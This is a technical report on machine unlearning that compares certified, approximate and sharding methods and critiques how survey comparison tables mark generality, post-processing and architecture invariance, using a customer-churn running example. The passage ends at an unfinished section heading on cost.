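# Comparing machine unlearning methods: generality across architectures, use on trained models and support for changing data

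## Machine unlearning and the kinds of method being compared

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget data and everything derived from it, completely and quickly. By July 2024, a search by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) for *Machine Unlearning* retrieved 972 papers on the subject.

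Privacy law supplied the first motive for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and a model may have memorised some of it. It is less settled how far that right applies to trained models. Wang and colleagues read the laws as covering the model as well as the database, while Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that lawmakers didn't have machine learning in mind when they wrote the right to be forgotten. Other motives have little to do with law. An attacker may have planted corrupted examples in the training set (data poisoning), or old records may describe customers whose tastes have since changed. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, describe someone who searches for a product once by accident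 and keeps getting recommendations for it, even after clearing the browser history. Developers of large language models also want to remove some kinds of knowledge, such as how to make weapons.

As a running example, suppose a company has trained a classifier on 10,000 customer records, one per user, to predict who will cancel a subscription. If 100 of those users ask the company to delete their records, those 100 records are the forget set and the other 9,900 are the retained set.

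Deleting 100 rows from a database takes seconds, but removing their influence from a classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is hard. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Training draws examples in random batches, and each update starts from weights that all the earlier updates produced, so a record used early affects every later update. There is also no log of which records influenced each weight.

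The safe approach is to discard the classifier and train a new one on the remaining 9,900 records. Researchers judge other methods against this retrained model because the deleted records had no part in its training. The drawback is the time retraining takes. In *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, Chen and Yang (2023) removed 0.5 per cent of the training data from T5-base, a fairly small language model they had trained to classify film reviews. Retraining took 6,685 seconds, against 1,200 for their unlearning method. For the larger T5-3b, the times were 26,855 and 9,240 seconds. A few hours is bearable once, but deletion requests keep arriving. Liu suggests that companies could collect the requests and satisfy them all at the next scheduled retraining, which many providers carry out anyway to keep their models current. This is a serious alternative to unlearning wherever the legal deadline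 allows it.

### The formal definition

Write A for the learning algorithm, D for the training data and F for the forget set. Then A(D) is the original model, and D∖F, meaning D with F taken out, is the retained set. An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model, the data and the forget set, and returns a new model. The requirement is

U(A(D), D, F) ≈ A(D∖F).

Both sides of this formula are probability distributions over models. If the company trains its classifier twice on the same 9,900 records with different random seeds, it gets two different sets of weights, so there is no single retrained model for U to reproduce. Instead, the distribution of models that U produces has to match the distribution that retraining produces. Unlearning is therefore a property of the procedure, and an inspector who sees only the final weights may be unable to confirm it. Liu gives the example of a straight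 line fitted to points that all lie exactly on it. Removing one point leaves the fitted line unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from the line whether the point was unlearned.

The definition also doesn't require the unlearned model to fail on the forget set. If a deleted customer resembles hundreds of others, a model that never saw that customer will still predict correctly, and so should the unlearned one. In Chen and Yang's experiment, the retrained T5-base still classified 92.5 per cent of the deleted reviews correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues say that unlearning should remove the knowledge a model has only because it trained on the forget set. They borrow a score for this from Feldman: the probability that a model trained with a given example gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, since no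 model would guess that label without training on it. An ordinary customer record may score close to zero, so there is very little to remove.

Removing knowledge is a different problem from removing specific examples. If a developer supplies fifty examples of dangerous chemistry as a forget set, matching a model retrained without those fifty will achieve little, because the rest of the training data contains the same chemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore propose to call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and to keep "unlearning" for the removal of the whole concept that the examples represent. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, instead want to keep "machine unlearning" for a precisely specified forget set and use terms such as suppression, editing or refusal for the rest. The two papers agree that a method that is good at one of these tasks may be useless for the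 other. This report uses "unlearning" in its older sense, with a definite forget set and the retrained model as the reference.

### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Unlearning methods differ in how closely U must match retraining. Exact unlearning requires U(A(D), D, F) to have the same distribution as A(D∖F). Retraining satisfies this trivially, and some other schemes satisfy it with less computation. The match is always relative to the learning algorithm A. If A trains a committee of twenty small models, exact unlearning gives the committee that A would have produced from the retained set, and that committee may be less accurate than one large model trained on the same records.

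Approximate unlearning requires only that the unlearned model be close to a retrained one. In the general definition given by Yoon and colleagues, the distance between the unlearned and retrained distributions, under a chosen measure, must be at most a tolerance τ. These distributions may describe the models' weights or their behaviour. Most approximate methods come with no proof that they meet any τ, and their developers use experiments to estimate how close they are to retraining.

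An updated model's weights can be very close to a retrained model's and still reveal that a deleted record was used in training. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy example, a linear regression in which each weight responds to exactly one training record. If the model is retrained without a record, that record's weight is exactly zero. An update that leaves the weight at 0.001 produces a model very close to the retrained one by any ordinary measure, but the nonzero weight reveals that the record was in the training data.

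Certified unlearning closes this gap with a proved bound on how well anyone could tell the two procedures apart. It borrows the form of differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models, the method must satisfy

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε sets how far the probabilities may differ in proportion, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. With both at zero the definition turns into exact unlearning.

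Proofs of this kind are easiest for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have such losses, but *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) also cites a certified method that handles non-convex losses by clipping gradients and parameters and then fine-tuning on the retained set. Certified methods can differ somewhat in what they guarantee, because the reference model can vary. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), for example, compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy unlearning procedure.

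### How the main families work

Sharding limits in advance how far any record's influence can spread. The best-known version is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues. The company could split its 10,000 records into 20 shards of 500, train a separate model on each, and let the 20 models vote on every prediction. If one user leaves, only one model needs retraining, on 499 records. Slicing reduces the work further. Each model trains on its shard a slice at a time, and the company stores the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from the last stored state that precedes the deleted record. For a single deletion with S shards and R slices per shard, the best possible speed-up is (R+1)S/2, or 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices. With that set-up and several requests to process, Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups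 of 4.63 times on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times on one of house numbers, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points. The measured speed-ups are much smaller because multiple requests can affect many shards. A hundred deletions scattered at random over the company's 20 shards would very likely touch every shard, so all 20 models would need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards.

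Influence-function methods leave the training data in one piece and calculate a correction to the weights. The version that Guo and colleagues use is a single step of Newton's method, an old recipe for finding the lowest point of a curve:

w′ = w + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w is the vector of weights in the original model and w′ the vector after unlearning. Δ is the summed gradient of the loss on the 100 deleted records, taken at w and including their share of any penalty on large weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the 9,900 retained records, also taken at w, with inverse H⁻¹. When training has finished, the gradients over all 10,000 records sum to zero. Without the 100 deleted records, the loss on the remaining 9,900 has gradient −Δ at w, so w no longer minimizes it. The Hessian describes how quickly that gradient changes as the weights move, and the step H⁻¹Δ would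 bring it back to zero if the loss were exactly quadratic.

For least-squares regression, the loss is quadratic, so the step produces exactly the retrained model. For logistic regression, it leaves a small error whose direction can reveal what the company deleted. Guo and colleagues hide this error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training, which is how they obtain their certificate. Most of the computation at deletion time goes into inverting H, and it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The step also relies on assumptions about the loss that hold less well for deep networks.

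Fine-tuning methods train the original model a little more. In the simplest version, the company continues training on the 9,900 retained records so that the influence of the other 100 fades. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, with nothing to protect the rest of the model. NegGrad+ combines the two, lowering the loss on the retained set while raising it on the forget set. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes the adjustable weight that balances these two goals. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested 18 approximate methods on image classifiers and found that plain fine-tuning was a reliable baseline once they had tuned its settings, while gradient ascent consistently did badly.

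Chen and Yang's results show that these methods can leave accuracy on the forget set either higher or lower than retraining would. The retrained T5-base got 92.5 per cent of the forget set right. Fine-tuning on the retained set left the figure at 96.5 per cent, so some influence of the forget set probably remained. Fine-tuning with the gradient reversed for the forget set lowered it to 68.6 per cent, far below what retraining would produce.

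Methods that add layers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small new component to change the model's behaviour. Chen and Yang insert one into each block of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and train it to agree with the original model on retained data and disagree with it on the forget set. Their method scored 65.7 per cent on the forget set. They count a lower score as better, and by that measure it beat every rival they tested. By the formal definition, however, it was the furthest from the retrained model of all the methods tested. Because the original weights remain, anyone who can remove the new layers can also recover the original classifier, including what it learned from deleted users' data.

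### Graph neural networks

The most explicit published comparison comes from work on graphs, and following it requires a rough understanding of graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes, such as people, connected by edges, such as friendships. In each layer of the network, every node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them, and updates its list of numbers. After a few layers, each node's numbers reflect both the node and its surroundings. The network then uses these numbers to classify nodes or predict missing edges.

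This makes deletion harder. If the company's 100 users belong to a social network, removing them means removing their friendships too, and their friends' numbers still contain traces of the deleted users. Sharding is also harder, because a random split cuts edges in the graph. *Graph Unlearning* (2021) instead finds communities in the graph and splits along their borders. In *GNNDELETE*, Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues (2023) use the added-layer method, freezing the trained network and learning small matrices that act only on nodes near a deleted edge.

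### Membership inference

The usual way to check whether unlearning worked is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Many models make more confident predictions about records they trained on than about new ones, which an attacker can exploit. To test its unlearned classifier, the company could mix the 100 deleted records with 100 that the model never saw and have the attacker sort them. An attacker who is right half the time is doing no better than guessing, so Cadet and colleagues use a score that reaches its maximum of 1 when the attack's accuracy is 50 per cent.

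A chance-level attack score isn't always the right target, because users who ask for deletion may be unusual customers whom an attacker could separate from the comparison group even on a model that never trained on them. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) therefore compares every attack score with the retrained model's score and does not treat a lower score as better in itself. The strength of the attack matters as well. Cadet and colleagues test every method with an attack that needs little computation, then test the methods that passed with a stronger attack that works example by example and needs much more. A failed attack is evidence only about that attack, whereas a certificate limits what any attacker could achieve, even with attacks not yet invented.

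### Three questions for a comparison table

Comparison tables list all these methods together, and much of what they record concerns three questions: which models a method works on, at what stage it is applied, and what kind of data it can handle. Bourtoule and colleagues listed "model agnostic" among their goals for unlearning in 2019, and tables now tend to label this column "general". The stage matters to the company in the example because it already has a trained classifier. If it never split its data into shards, it can't use SISA without starting over, so it needs a post-processing method, which works on a finished model whose training made no provision for deletion. On the kind of data, *Dynamic Graph Unlearning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a fixed graph from a dated sequence of events, such as one user connecting to another on a given day. Elsewhere, "dynamic"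 can mean that new records keep coming in, or that deletion requests arrive one after another.

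## Reading a published comparison table

The paper on dynamic graphs by Zhang and colleagues contains a small comparison table whose columns match these three questions closely, so it is a good one to take apart first. It covers ten methods for graph neural networks. Nine are earlier methods, and the tenth is their own, Gradient Transformation, which trains a small auxiliary network to turn the gradient for a deletion request into a change in the model's weights. One column gives the type of graph, static or dynamic. The other three contain circles: full if a method meets the criterion, half-filled if it meets it partly, and empty if it doesn't. "Architecture invariant" means that the method leaves the model's structure as it was. Six of the ten rows look like this:

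| Method | Approach | Graph | General | Post-processing | Architecture invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphEraser | Sharding | Static | Full | Empty | Full |
| CGU | Influence function | Static | Empty | Full | Full |
| GIF | Influence function | Static | Half | Full | Full |
| GNNDelete | Added layers | Static | Full | Full | Empty |
| GraphGuard | Fine-tuning | Static | Full | Full | Full |
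| Gradient Transformation | Learned weight update | Dynamic | Full | Full | Full |

### How three methods got their marks

GraphEraser, the method from *Graph Unlearning*, is a version of SISA for graphs. It can train any type of network on the separate parts, so it gets a full circle for "general". It gets an empty circle for "post-processing" because, as in SISA, the data has to be split before training. The full circle for "architecture invariant" is more debatable. GraphEraser adds no layers to the networks it trains, but a company moving to it from a single network ends up with many networks and a learned rule for weighting their predictions. That is arguably a bigger change than the extra layers that kept GNNDelete from getting a full circle.

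CGU (certified graph unlearning) corrects the weights of a trained network with an influence function, so it gets full circles for "post-processing" and "architecture invariant". Its empty circle for "general" reflects a theoretical concern. Zhang and colleagues argue that influence-function methods for graphs rely on formulas that assume simple networks, such as linear ones, and that the corrections may be inaccurate on more complex designs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* that CGU's analysis covers only linear models. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the concern by running CGU on a more complex network.

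GIF belongs to the same family but gets a half-filled circle. The complaint is that its correction depends on how many layers the network has, so anyone using it must know something about the architecture. This would matter to an outsider with no access to the model's internals, but a company that trained the network itself knows how many layers it has, so GIF may be general enough for its purposes. Xu and colleagues list "applicable to different models" among GIF's strengths.

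GNNDelete works with many kinds of graph network and needs no preparation, so it has full circles for "general" and "post-processing". Its empty circle is there because it adds layers to the trained network. Zhang and colleagues care about the added layers because some networks run on devices with very little space. The layers may hardly matter to a company that runs its model on a server.

The choice of columns also affects how the methods compare. Zhang and colleagues describe five limitations of earlier methods, but the table has columns for only three: preparation before training, design for a specific model, and changes to the architecture. The other two are heavy memory use and overfitting to the forget set, in which the model's behaviour on the deleted data changes far more than it would with retraining. Because overfitting has no column, GraphGuard and Gradient Transformation both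 have three full circles and differ in the table only by graph type. A memory column might also have made Zhang and colleagues' own method look less complete, since they acknowledge that it could run short of memory on larger models.

### What Zhang and colleagues ran, and what they left out

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared Gradient Transformation with retraining and two forms of fine-tuning. One form trains the network to keep predicting the retained connections and stop predicting the deleted ones. The other trains it only on the deleted connections, to show how badly a model overfits when it isn't also trained on the retained ones.

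The experiments left out sharding methods because these require preparation before training, and the models tested were already trained. This is a sensible reason, but it means the results don't show how much accuracy or time a developer would gain or lose by choosing sharding from the start.

The comparison leaves out influence-function methods mainly because the Hessian needs too much memory. One of the test networks, DyGFormer, has 4.146 megabytes of weights, or about 1.04 million weights at four bytes each. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so it would have about 1.07 trillion entries and take up 4.298 terabytes, more than any ordinary graphics processor can hold.

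The calculation is correct for a Hessian stored in full, but some influence-function methods avoid storing it, so memory alone doesn't rule out the whole family. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Mehta and colleagues that updates only the most influential weights. Nguyen and colleagues describe another, by Peste and colleagues, that replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is much easier to invert. A better argument from Zhang and colleagues is that existing influence-function methods for graphs use the graph's fixed structure to decide which neighbours a deletion affects, so they would need redesigning for a graph that changes over time, however much memory is available.

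GNNDelete's absence from the experiments is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues say they focus on methods that are both general and post-processing, and their own table marks GNNDelete as both. Their only stated objection is that its extra layers take up space. GraphGuard came closest to being tested, because the fuller of the two fine-tuning baselines resembles it.

Full circles in the same column can rest on very different evidence. Zhang and colleagues marked Gradient Transformation as "general" after testing it on three dynamic graph networks with different designs, but they gave GraphEraser the same mark based on their reading of how the method works. That reading is probably right, but only a test would show how much accuracy GraphEraser would lose on any of those networks.

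### Generality as a heading

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, by Nguyen and colleagues, has a much broader table, which compares fourteen kinds of method across sixteen columns. A tick means full support, a cross means none and a dash means partial or indirect support. The columns include design requirements, such as speed and provable guarantees, and the kinds of thing a user might want removed, from a single item to a whole class. No column is for generality. Instead, the survey divides the rows into three groups: "model-agnostic", "model-intrinsic" (meant for one type of model) and "data-driven" (built around splitting, altering or weighing the training data).

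Nguyen and colleagues put SISA in the data-driven group because it works by partitioning the data, even though Bourtoule and colleagues designed it to be model-agnostic. Someone who looks only in the model-agnostic group for a method that works on any model would therefore miss it. The three headings overlap, since a method can split data and also suit every kind of model, but each row can appear under only one heading.

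The model-agnostic group also includes methods that look specialised. Decremental learning, for instance, covers techniques for support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and for k-means, which sorts data into clusters. Statistical query learning trains a model from sums over the data, so deleting a record only requires recomputing the sums. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say this method doesn't scale to complex models such as deep neural networks.

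Methods based on influence functions appear under all three headings. The model-agnostic group includes Guo and colleagues' method, as a form of certified removal. The model-intrinsic group includes Izzo and colleagues' method for linear and logistic models, and the data-driven group includes Peste and colleagues' method. These methods differ, but the headings don't show that they share a central idea.

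The survey also has two standards for "model-agnostic". In their list of design requirements, Nguyen and colleagues write that an unlearning process should be generic across learning algorithms and models, "especially with provable guarantees as well". They are more lenient when they sort the methods, counting a method as model-agnostic if its core idea also gives practical results on complex models, even if the proofs hold only for a class such as linear models. Guo and colleagues' method meets only the lenient standard. Its certificate doesn't cover deep neural networks, so the heading "model-agnostic" could easily mislead the company in the running example if it needs a certificate for such a network.

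Each row can also stand for several papers. The row for certified removal cites four:

- Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear models with convex losses.
- Golatkar and colleagues give a bound on the information left behind in models trained by stochastic gradient descent, including deep networks.
- Neel and colleagues extend the guarantees to weakly convex losses.
- Ullah and colleagues achieve exact unlearning for a stream of deletion requests.

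The four papers share one set of marks, although one paper is about exact unlearning and the other three are about approximate unlearning. No single mark in the "exact" column can describe all four equally well.

The survey by Xu and colleagues avoids most of this by giving nearly every paper its own row. It compares 29 methods and lists each one's goal, design ideas, strengths and weaknesses in short phrases. Guo and colleagues' method relies on convexity and needs a computationally intensive matrix inversion. Golatkar and colleagues' method relies on the stability of the training procedure and is also computationally intensive.

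When a table uses free phrases, its rows don't have to address the same questions. Xu and colleagues mention one weakness of GNNDelete, that it works only when the graph is fixed and fully known during training. Zhang and colleagues mark two faults against it, its restriction to static graphs and its added layers. If a weakness is missing from a table like Xu and colleagues', the method may still have it.

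### Opposite verdicts on "model-agnostic"

The sharpest disagreement over generality is between Xu and colleagues and *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026). Xu and colleagues write that exact methods often suit only particular models or data structures, whereas many approximate methods are "more model-agnostic". In the "model agnostic" column of a table, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues put "Yes" for exact unlearning and "No" for approximate unlearning. They also put "No" in all four rows for certified methods, which Nguyen and colleagues call model-agnostic.

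| Family | Nguyen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Spread over several groups | Often tied to particular models, though SISA suits any | Yes |
| Approximate, without a certificate | Spread over several groups; teacher–student methods are model-agnostic | Many are "more model-agnostic" | No |
| Certified | Model-agnostic | Several rely on convexity | No |

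The two tables differ on exact unlearning mostly because they include different methods. Xu and colleagues include eight exact methods based on sharding. Apart from SISA, nearly all of them are for one kind of model or setting: random forests, k-means, graph networks, recommender systems or federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues include only retraining and SISA. They mention exact methods for clustering, tree ensembles and graphs in the text but leave them out of the table. Both groups agree that SISA works with any model, and they would probably agree about the specialised methods too if both had included them in their tables.

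For approximate methods, the difference probably comes from what counts as another model. The approximate row in Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' table covers three papers. Their techniques include randomly relabelling the forget set and teacher–student training, in which the model learns to imitate a well-trained network on the retained set and an untrained one on the forget set. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues give these methods a "Yes" for non-convex losses, so they accept that the methods work on neural networks, but they don't explain the "No" for "model agnostic" in the accompanying discussion.

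A likely reason is that fine-tuning methods adjust weights by following gradients, and not every model has weights of that kind. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues test their method on both neural networks and XGBoost, which makes predictions by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits, so it has no smooth set of weights for gradients to adjust. A fine-tuning method could therefore work on every common neural network and still be useless for XGBoost. A single column headed "model-agnostic" can't distinguish methods that work across neural networks from those that work across machine learning models as a whole.

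A certified method may also run on a model that its proof doesn't cover. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues object that many certificates require a convex loss, or at least a smooth one, whose gradient doesn't change abruptly. This explains most, but not all, of their "No" marks for certified methods. One recent method, which adds noise while fine-tuning on the retained set, gets a "No" for "model agnostic" even though they say it handles non-convex losses and doesn't need smoothness. They present it as a method for neural networks, so here too the "No" may mean that it doesn't extend to other kinds of model.

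DeltaGrad stores the weights and gradients from the original training run, then uses them to approximate how training would have gone without the deleted records. In their comparison table, Xu and colleagues list its applicability to general models trained by gradient descent as a strength and its reliance on strong convexity as a weakness. These statements are compatible if the first describes where the procedure can run and the second describes where its theory holds. A single yes-or-no column could not record both.

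*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), a different paper from Nguyen and colleagues' similarly titled survey, includes a table that lists the type of model each method was built for: linear models for Guo and colleagues, deep neural networks for two methods by Golatkar and colleagues, and random forests, decision trees or generative networks for others. Listing the model type suggests less breadth than a tick for "general", but it is much easier to check. The table would need a second column to separate the models a method can run on from those its proof covers.

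### Columns that suit their authors

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues include their own method, efficient unlearning with privacy guarantees (EUPG), in their table, and it scores best. To use it, the company in the running example would first make a protected copy of its 10,000 customer records, for instance by shuffling identifying details among similar customers. It would train a model on the protected records, save that model, and fine-tune a copy of it on the original records to get the version that customers use. When 100 users ask for deletion, the company would fine-tune the saved model on the other 9,900 original records.

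EUPG gets a "Yes" for non-convex losses, for needing no smoothness and for being model-agnostic, and its unlearning cost is listed as "Low". It also gets the best entry, "Broad", for "privacy model flexibility", the range of privacy guarantees a method can use. That column could hardly have favoured any other method, since every certified method gets a "No" and the column doesn't apply to exact and approximate methods.

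The table omits two criteria on which EUPG would do badly. The first is use on models that are already trained. EUPG needs a protected copy of the data before training starts, which would rule it out for a company that already has a classifier trained without one. The second is how closely the result matches the retrained model, which EUPG doesn't aim to do. After deletion, the 100 users still influence the classifier through the protected versions of their records. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because anonymised data no longer counts as personal data under European law. If they are right, the company may meet its legal duty without unlearning in the sense used in this report. That might satisfy a regulator, but probably not someone trying to remove poisoned records.

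The cost column also makes EUPG look better than a fuller accounting would, because it covers only unlearning. It leaves out the work of protecting the data and training the first model, which happens before anyone asks for a deletion. "Low" and "Moderate" have no units, so the company can't use them to judge whether a request would take minutes or hours.

A comparison table can be biased without bad faith, even if every mark in it is accurate. Researchers usually notice a fault in existing methods, design a method without it, and then make a table with a column for that fault. The bias comes from leaving out the faults that the new method introduces or shares with older ones.

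Surveys have the same problem even when their authors aren't proposing a method. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a table that compares it with earlier surveys. It describes most of them as too broad or too narrow. It criticises the two closest to it for classifying methods by which parameters change, and for listing datasets and metrics without analysing them. Qiu and colleagues classify methods by stage and analyse the datasets and metrics, so their survey does better on the criteria they chose. Their reason for classifying by stage is that some methods can update all of a model's parameters, only some of them, or a small added set, so a classification by parameters would split one method across several categories.

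Their classification makes "post-processing" a heading, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with "model-agnostic". It separates methods that change training, methods that modify a trained model, and methods that leave the parameters alone and adjust the inputs or outputs. This is useful to someone who already has a trained model. But it covers only methods for large generative language models, so it is little help in judging whether a method works across different kinds of models.

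Qiu and colleagues also point out that retraining a large language model is usually infeasible, so researchers can't compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Instead, they test whether the model still remembers the forget set and has kept its other knowledge. "Effective" may therefore mean something different in a table of language-model methods than in a table of methods for small image classifiers, which researchers can retrain for comparison.

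### What the tables are good for

Comparison tables are most reliable where a mark follows directly from how a method works, because no experiment could change it. For example, SISA has to split the data before training, and GNNDelete adds layers. The company with a finished classifier can therefore rule out SISA, GraphEraser and EUPG unless it is willing to retrain.

Marks for generality need more care. A "Yes" is a reason to check the original paper for which models the experiments used and which ones the proof covers. A "No" is also worth checking, since it may mean only that the method doesn't work on decision trees, which doesn't matter to a company with a neural network. The short phrases in Xu and colleagues' survey are often more useful here than ticks because they name a condition, such as "Relies on convexity", that the company can check against its own model.

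The tables also work well as indexes. A newcomer can use Nguyen and colleagues' survey to find representative papers for a dozen or more kinds of method. But these indexes go out of date. Nguyen and colleagues' survey, first released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2025, describes certified removal as mainly suited to linear models, whereas Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, writing in 2026, list two certified methods that handle non-convex losses.

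The tables are much less useful for ranking the methods that remain. GraphGuard and Gradient Transformation have the same circle total, but the fine-tuning baseline that resembles GraphGuard did much worse than Gradient Transformation in some of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments.

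## Checking whether a method works across model architectures

In their table, Zhang and colleagues give GraphEraser a full circle for "general" and GIF a half circle. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GIF*, had already run both methods on four kinds of graph neural network, and GIF did far better. In one experiment they deleted 5 per cent of the connections in Cora, a dataset of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, and measured how well each network then classified the papers, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. On a graph attention network (GAT), retraining scored 0.880, GIF 0.865 and one version of GraphEraser 0.343. On a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the same version of GraphEraser scored 0.661, against 0.805 for retraining.

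GraphEraser should keep its circle if "general" means only that a method runs, because it ran on all four networks. A developer could also use "general" to mean that a method's guarantee covers many architectures, that it forgets and preserves accuracy equally well on all of them, or that its computing requirements stay manageable on all of them. A method can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each needs a separate test.

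### Does it run?

A developer can do much of this test without running the method, by listing what it needs from a model and checking that the architecture supplies it. SISA needs only a training routine, fine-tuning methods need gradients, and influence-function methods need second derivatives too. GIF also needs the number of layers, because each layer of a graph network passes messages one step further. If two friends in a social network disconnect and the model has two layers, its predictions may change for people up to two steps from either friend, so GIF has to include those people in its correction.

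The last step is to run the code on the new architecture and record every change it needs. If each network requires rewriting the method's core, "adaptable" describes the method more accurately than "general".

### Does the guarantee hold?

The Newton update of Guo and colleagues shows why a procedure can run on models that its proof doesn't cover. Its step, H⁻¹Δ, in effect divides a gradient by a curvature. With a single weight, a gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 1 give a step of 0.01. If the curvature is 0.001, the step is 10, which may land far outside the region where the calculation is valid. If the curvature is negative, the step goes towards a maximum of the loss.

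Convexity rules out negative curvature. Guo and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the curvature above a fixed minimum and gives the loss exactly one lowest point. Having a single lowest point matters because a certificate compares the updated model with a retrained one. A deep network's loss has many valleys, so retraining may end in a different valley from the original model, and a local correction cannot reach it. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) still assumes convexity for this reason, and lists transformers and multilayer perceptrons among the models for which its assumptions have yet to be checked.

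The theorem that Guo and colleagues proved limits how much gradient remains on the retained set after the update, since a perfect update would leave none. For logistic regression on n records, each scaled to length 1 or less, the remaining gradient after one deletion is at most

1 / (λ²(n − 1)),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For the company's 10,000 customer records and λ = 0.01, the limit is about 1. With λ = 0.001 it is about 100, and with no penalty there is no limit at all. The random term in the training loss has to be large enough to hide whatever gradient might remain, so a weaker penalty means more noise or fewer deletions before the company must retrain. (A second bound, calculated from the actual data, is much tighter in practice.)

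Guo and colleagues report results for deep networks, but they apply their deletion method only to a linear classifier on top. In one experiment, a network trained on public images extracts features from each picture, and only the classifier learns from data that someone might ask to delete. On a scene-recognition task, this classifier could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining, but supporting that many lowered its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. If the feature network has also learned from private data, it needs differentially private training. With house-number images and ε of about 0.1, this second approach reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 22.7 per cent for a network trained privately from end to end. A company could use either approach with almost any feature network, but the certificate wouldn't cover a network that it had trained on customer records in the ordinary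 way.

Certificates for whole neural networks have come a long way since then. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, start from the trained weights, shrink them if their overall length exceeds a limit C₀, and then repeat the following step:

new weights = old weights − γ(clipped gradient + λ · old weights) + random noise.

The gradient comes from the retained set only, γ is the learning rate, and "clipped" means shortened to length C₁ if it was longer. If we run this procedure from both the original model and a model retrained without the forget set, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and the clipped gradients can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁ in each step, whatever shape the loss has. Because the gap has a known bound, we can choose enough noise to hide it without assuming that the loss is convex or smooth. *SoK* (2026), a survey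 of the field, describes noisy fine-tuning of this kind as the typical approach for non-convex models.

In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) keep a copy of the weights from partway through training. When a deletion request arrives, they reload the copy, train on the retained set for the last K of the original T steps, and add noise once at the end. Their proof doesn't need the loss to be convex, but it assumes that the loss is smooth, that no gradient exceeds a fixed length, and that training used plain gradient descent on the full dataset.

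The amount of noise is a bigger difficulty. When the forget set is small, the noise that the theorem requires is roughly proportional to

(1 + ηL)ᵀ − (1 + ηL)ᴷ,

where η is the learning rate and L measures how fast the gradient can change. Suppose ηL is 0.01 and training took 1,000 steps. Going back 740 steps reduces the required noise by only about 8 per cent compared with not going back at all. Even going back 990 steps, which is nearly a full retraining, leaves about 9 per cent of it. The proof allows for the worst case, in which small differences between two training runs keep growing, and real runs may stay much closer together. But the certificate depends on the worst case.

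Koloskova and colleagues object to this exponential growth and to the smoothness assumption, which excludes networks whose activation functions have a kink. Mu and Klabjan tested two networks, and one of them, the convolutional image network ResNet-18, uses such a function (ReLU), so strictly speaking their theorem doesn't apply to it. They also estimated the constants by sampling, trained on large batches instead of the full dataset, and fixed the noise at the same small value for several comparisons. These shortcuts are sensible in an experiment, but they mean that a table should list the ResNet-18 results as evidence about performance, not as evidence that the guarantee extends to ResNet-18.

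Much recent work is narrower than this. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) assumes strong convexity, and the proofs in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) cover two-layer ReLU networks. To test a guarantee, the developer should check each of the theorem's assumptions against the actual activation functions, optimizer and loss, then check that the experiment used as much noise as the theorem requires. Running the method on more architectures can't replace these checks, because no experiment can show that an assumption is true in every case.

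### Does the cost stay bearable?

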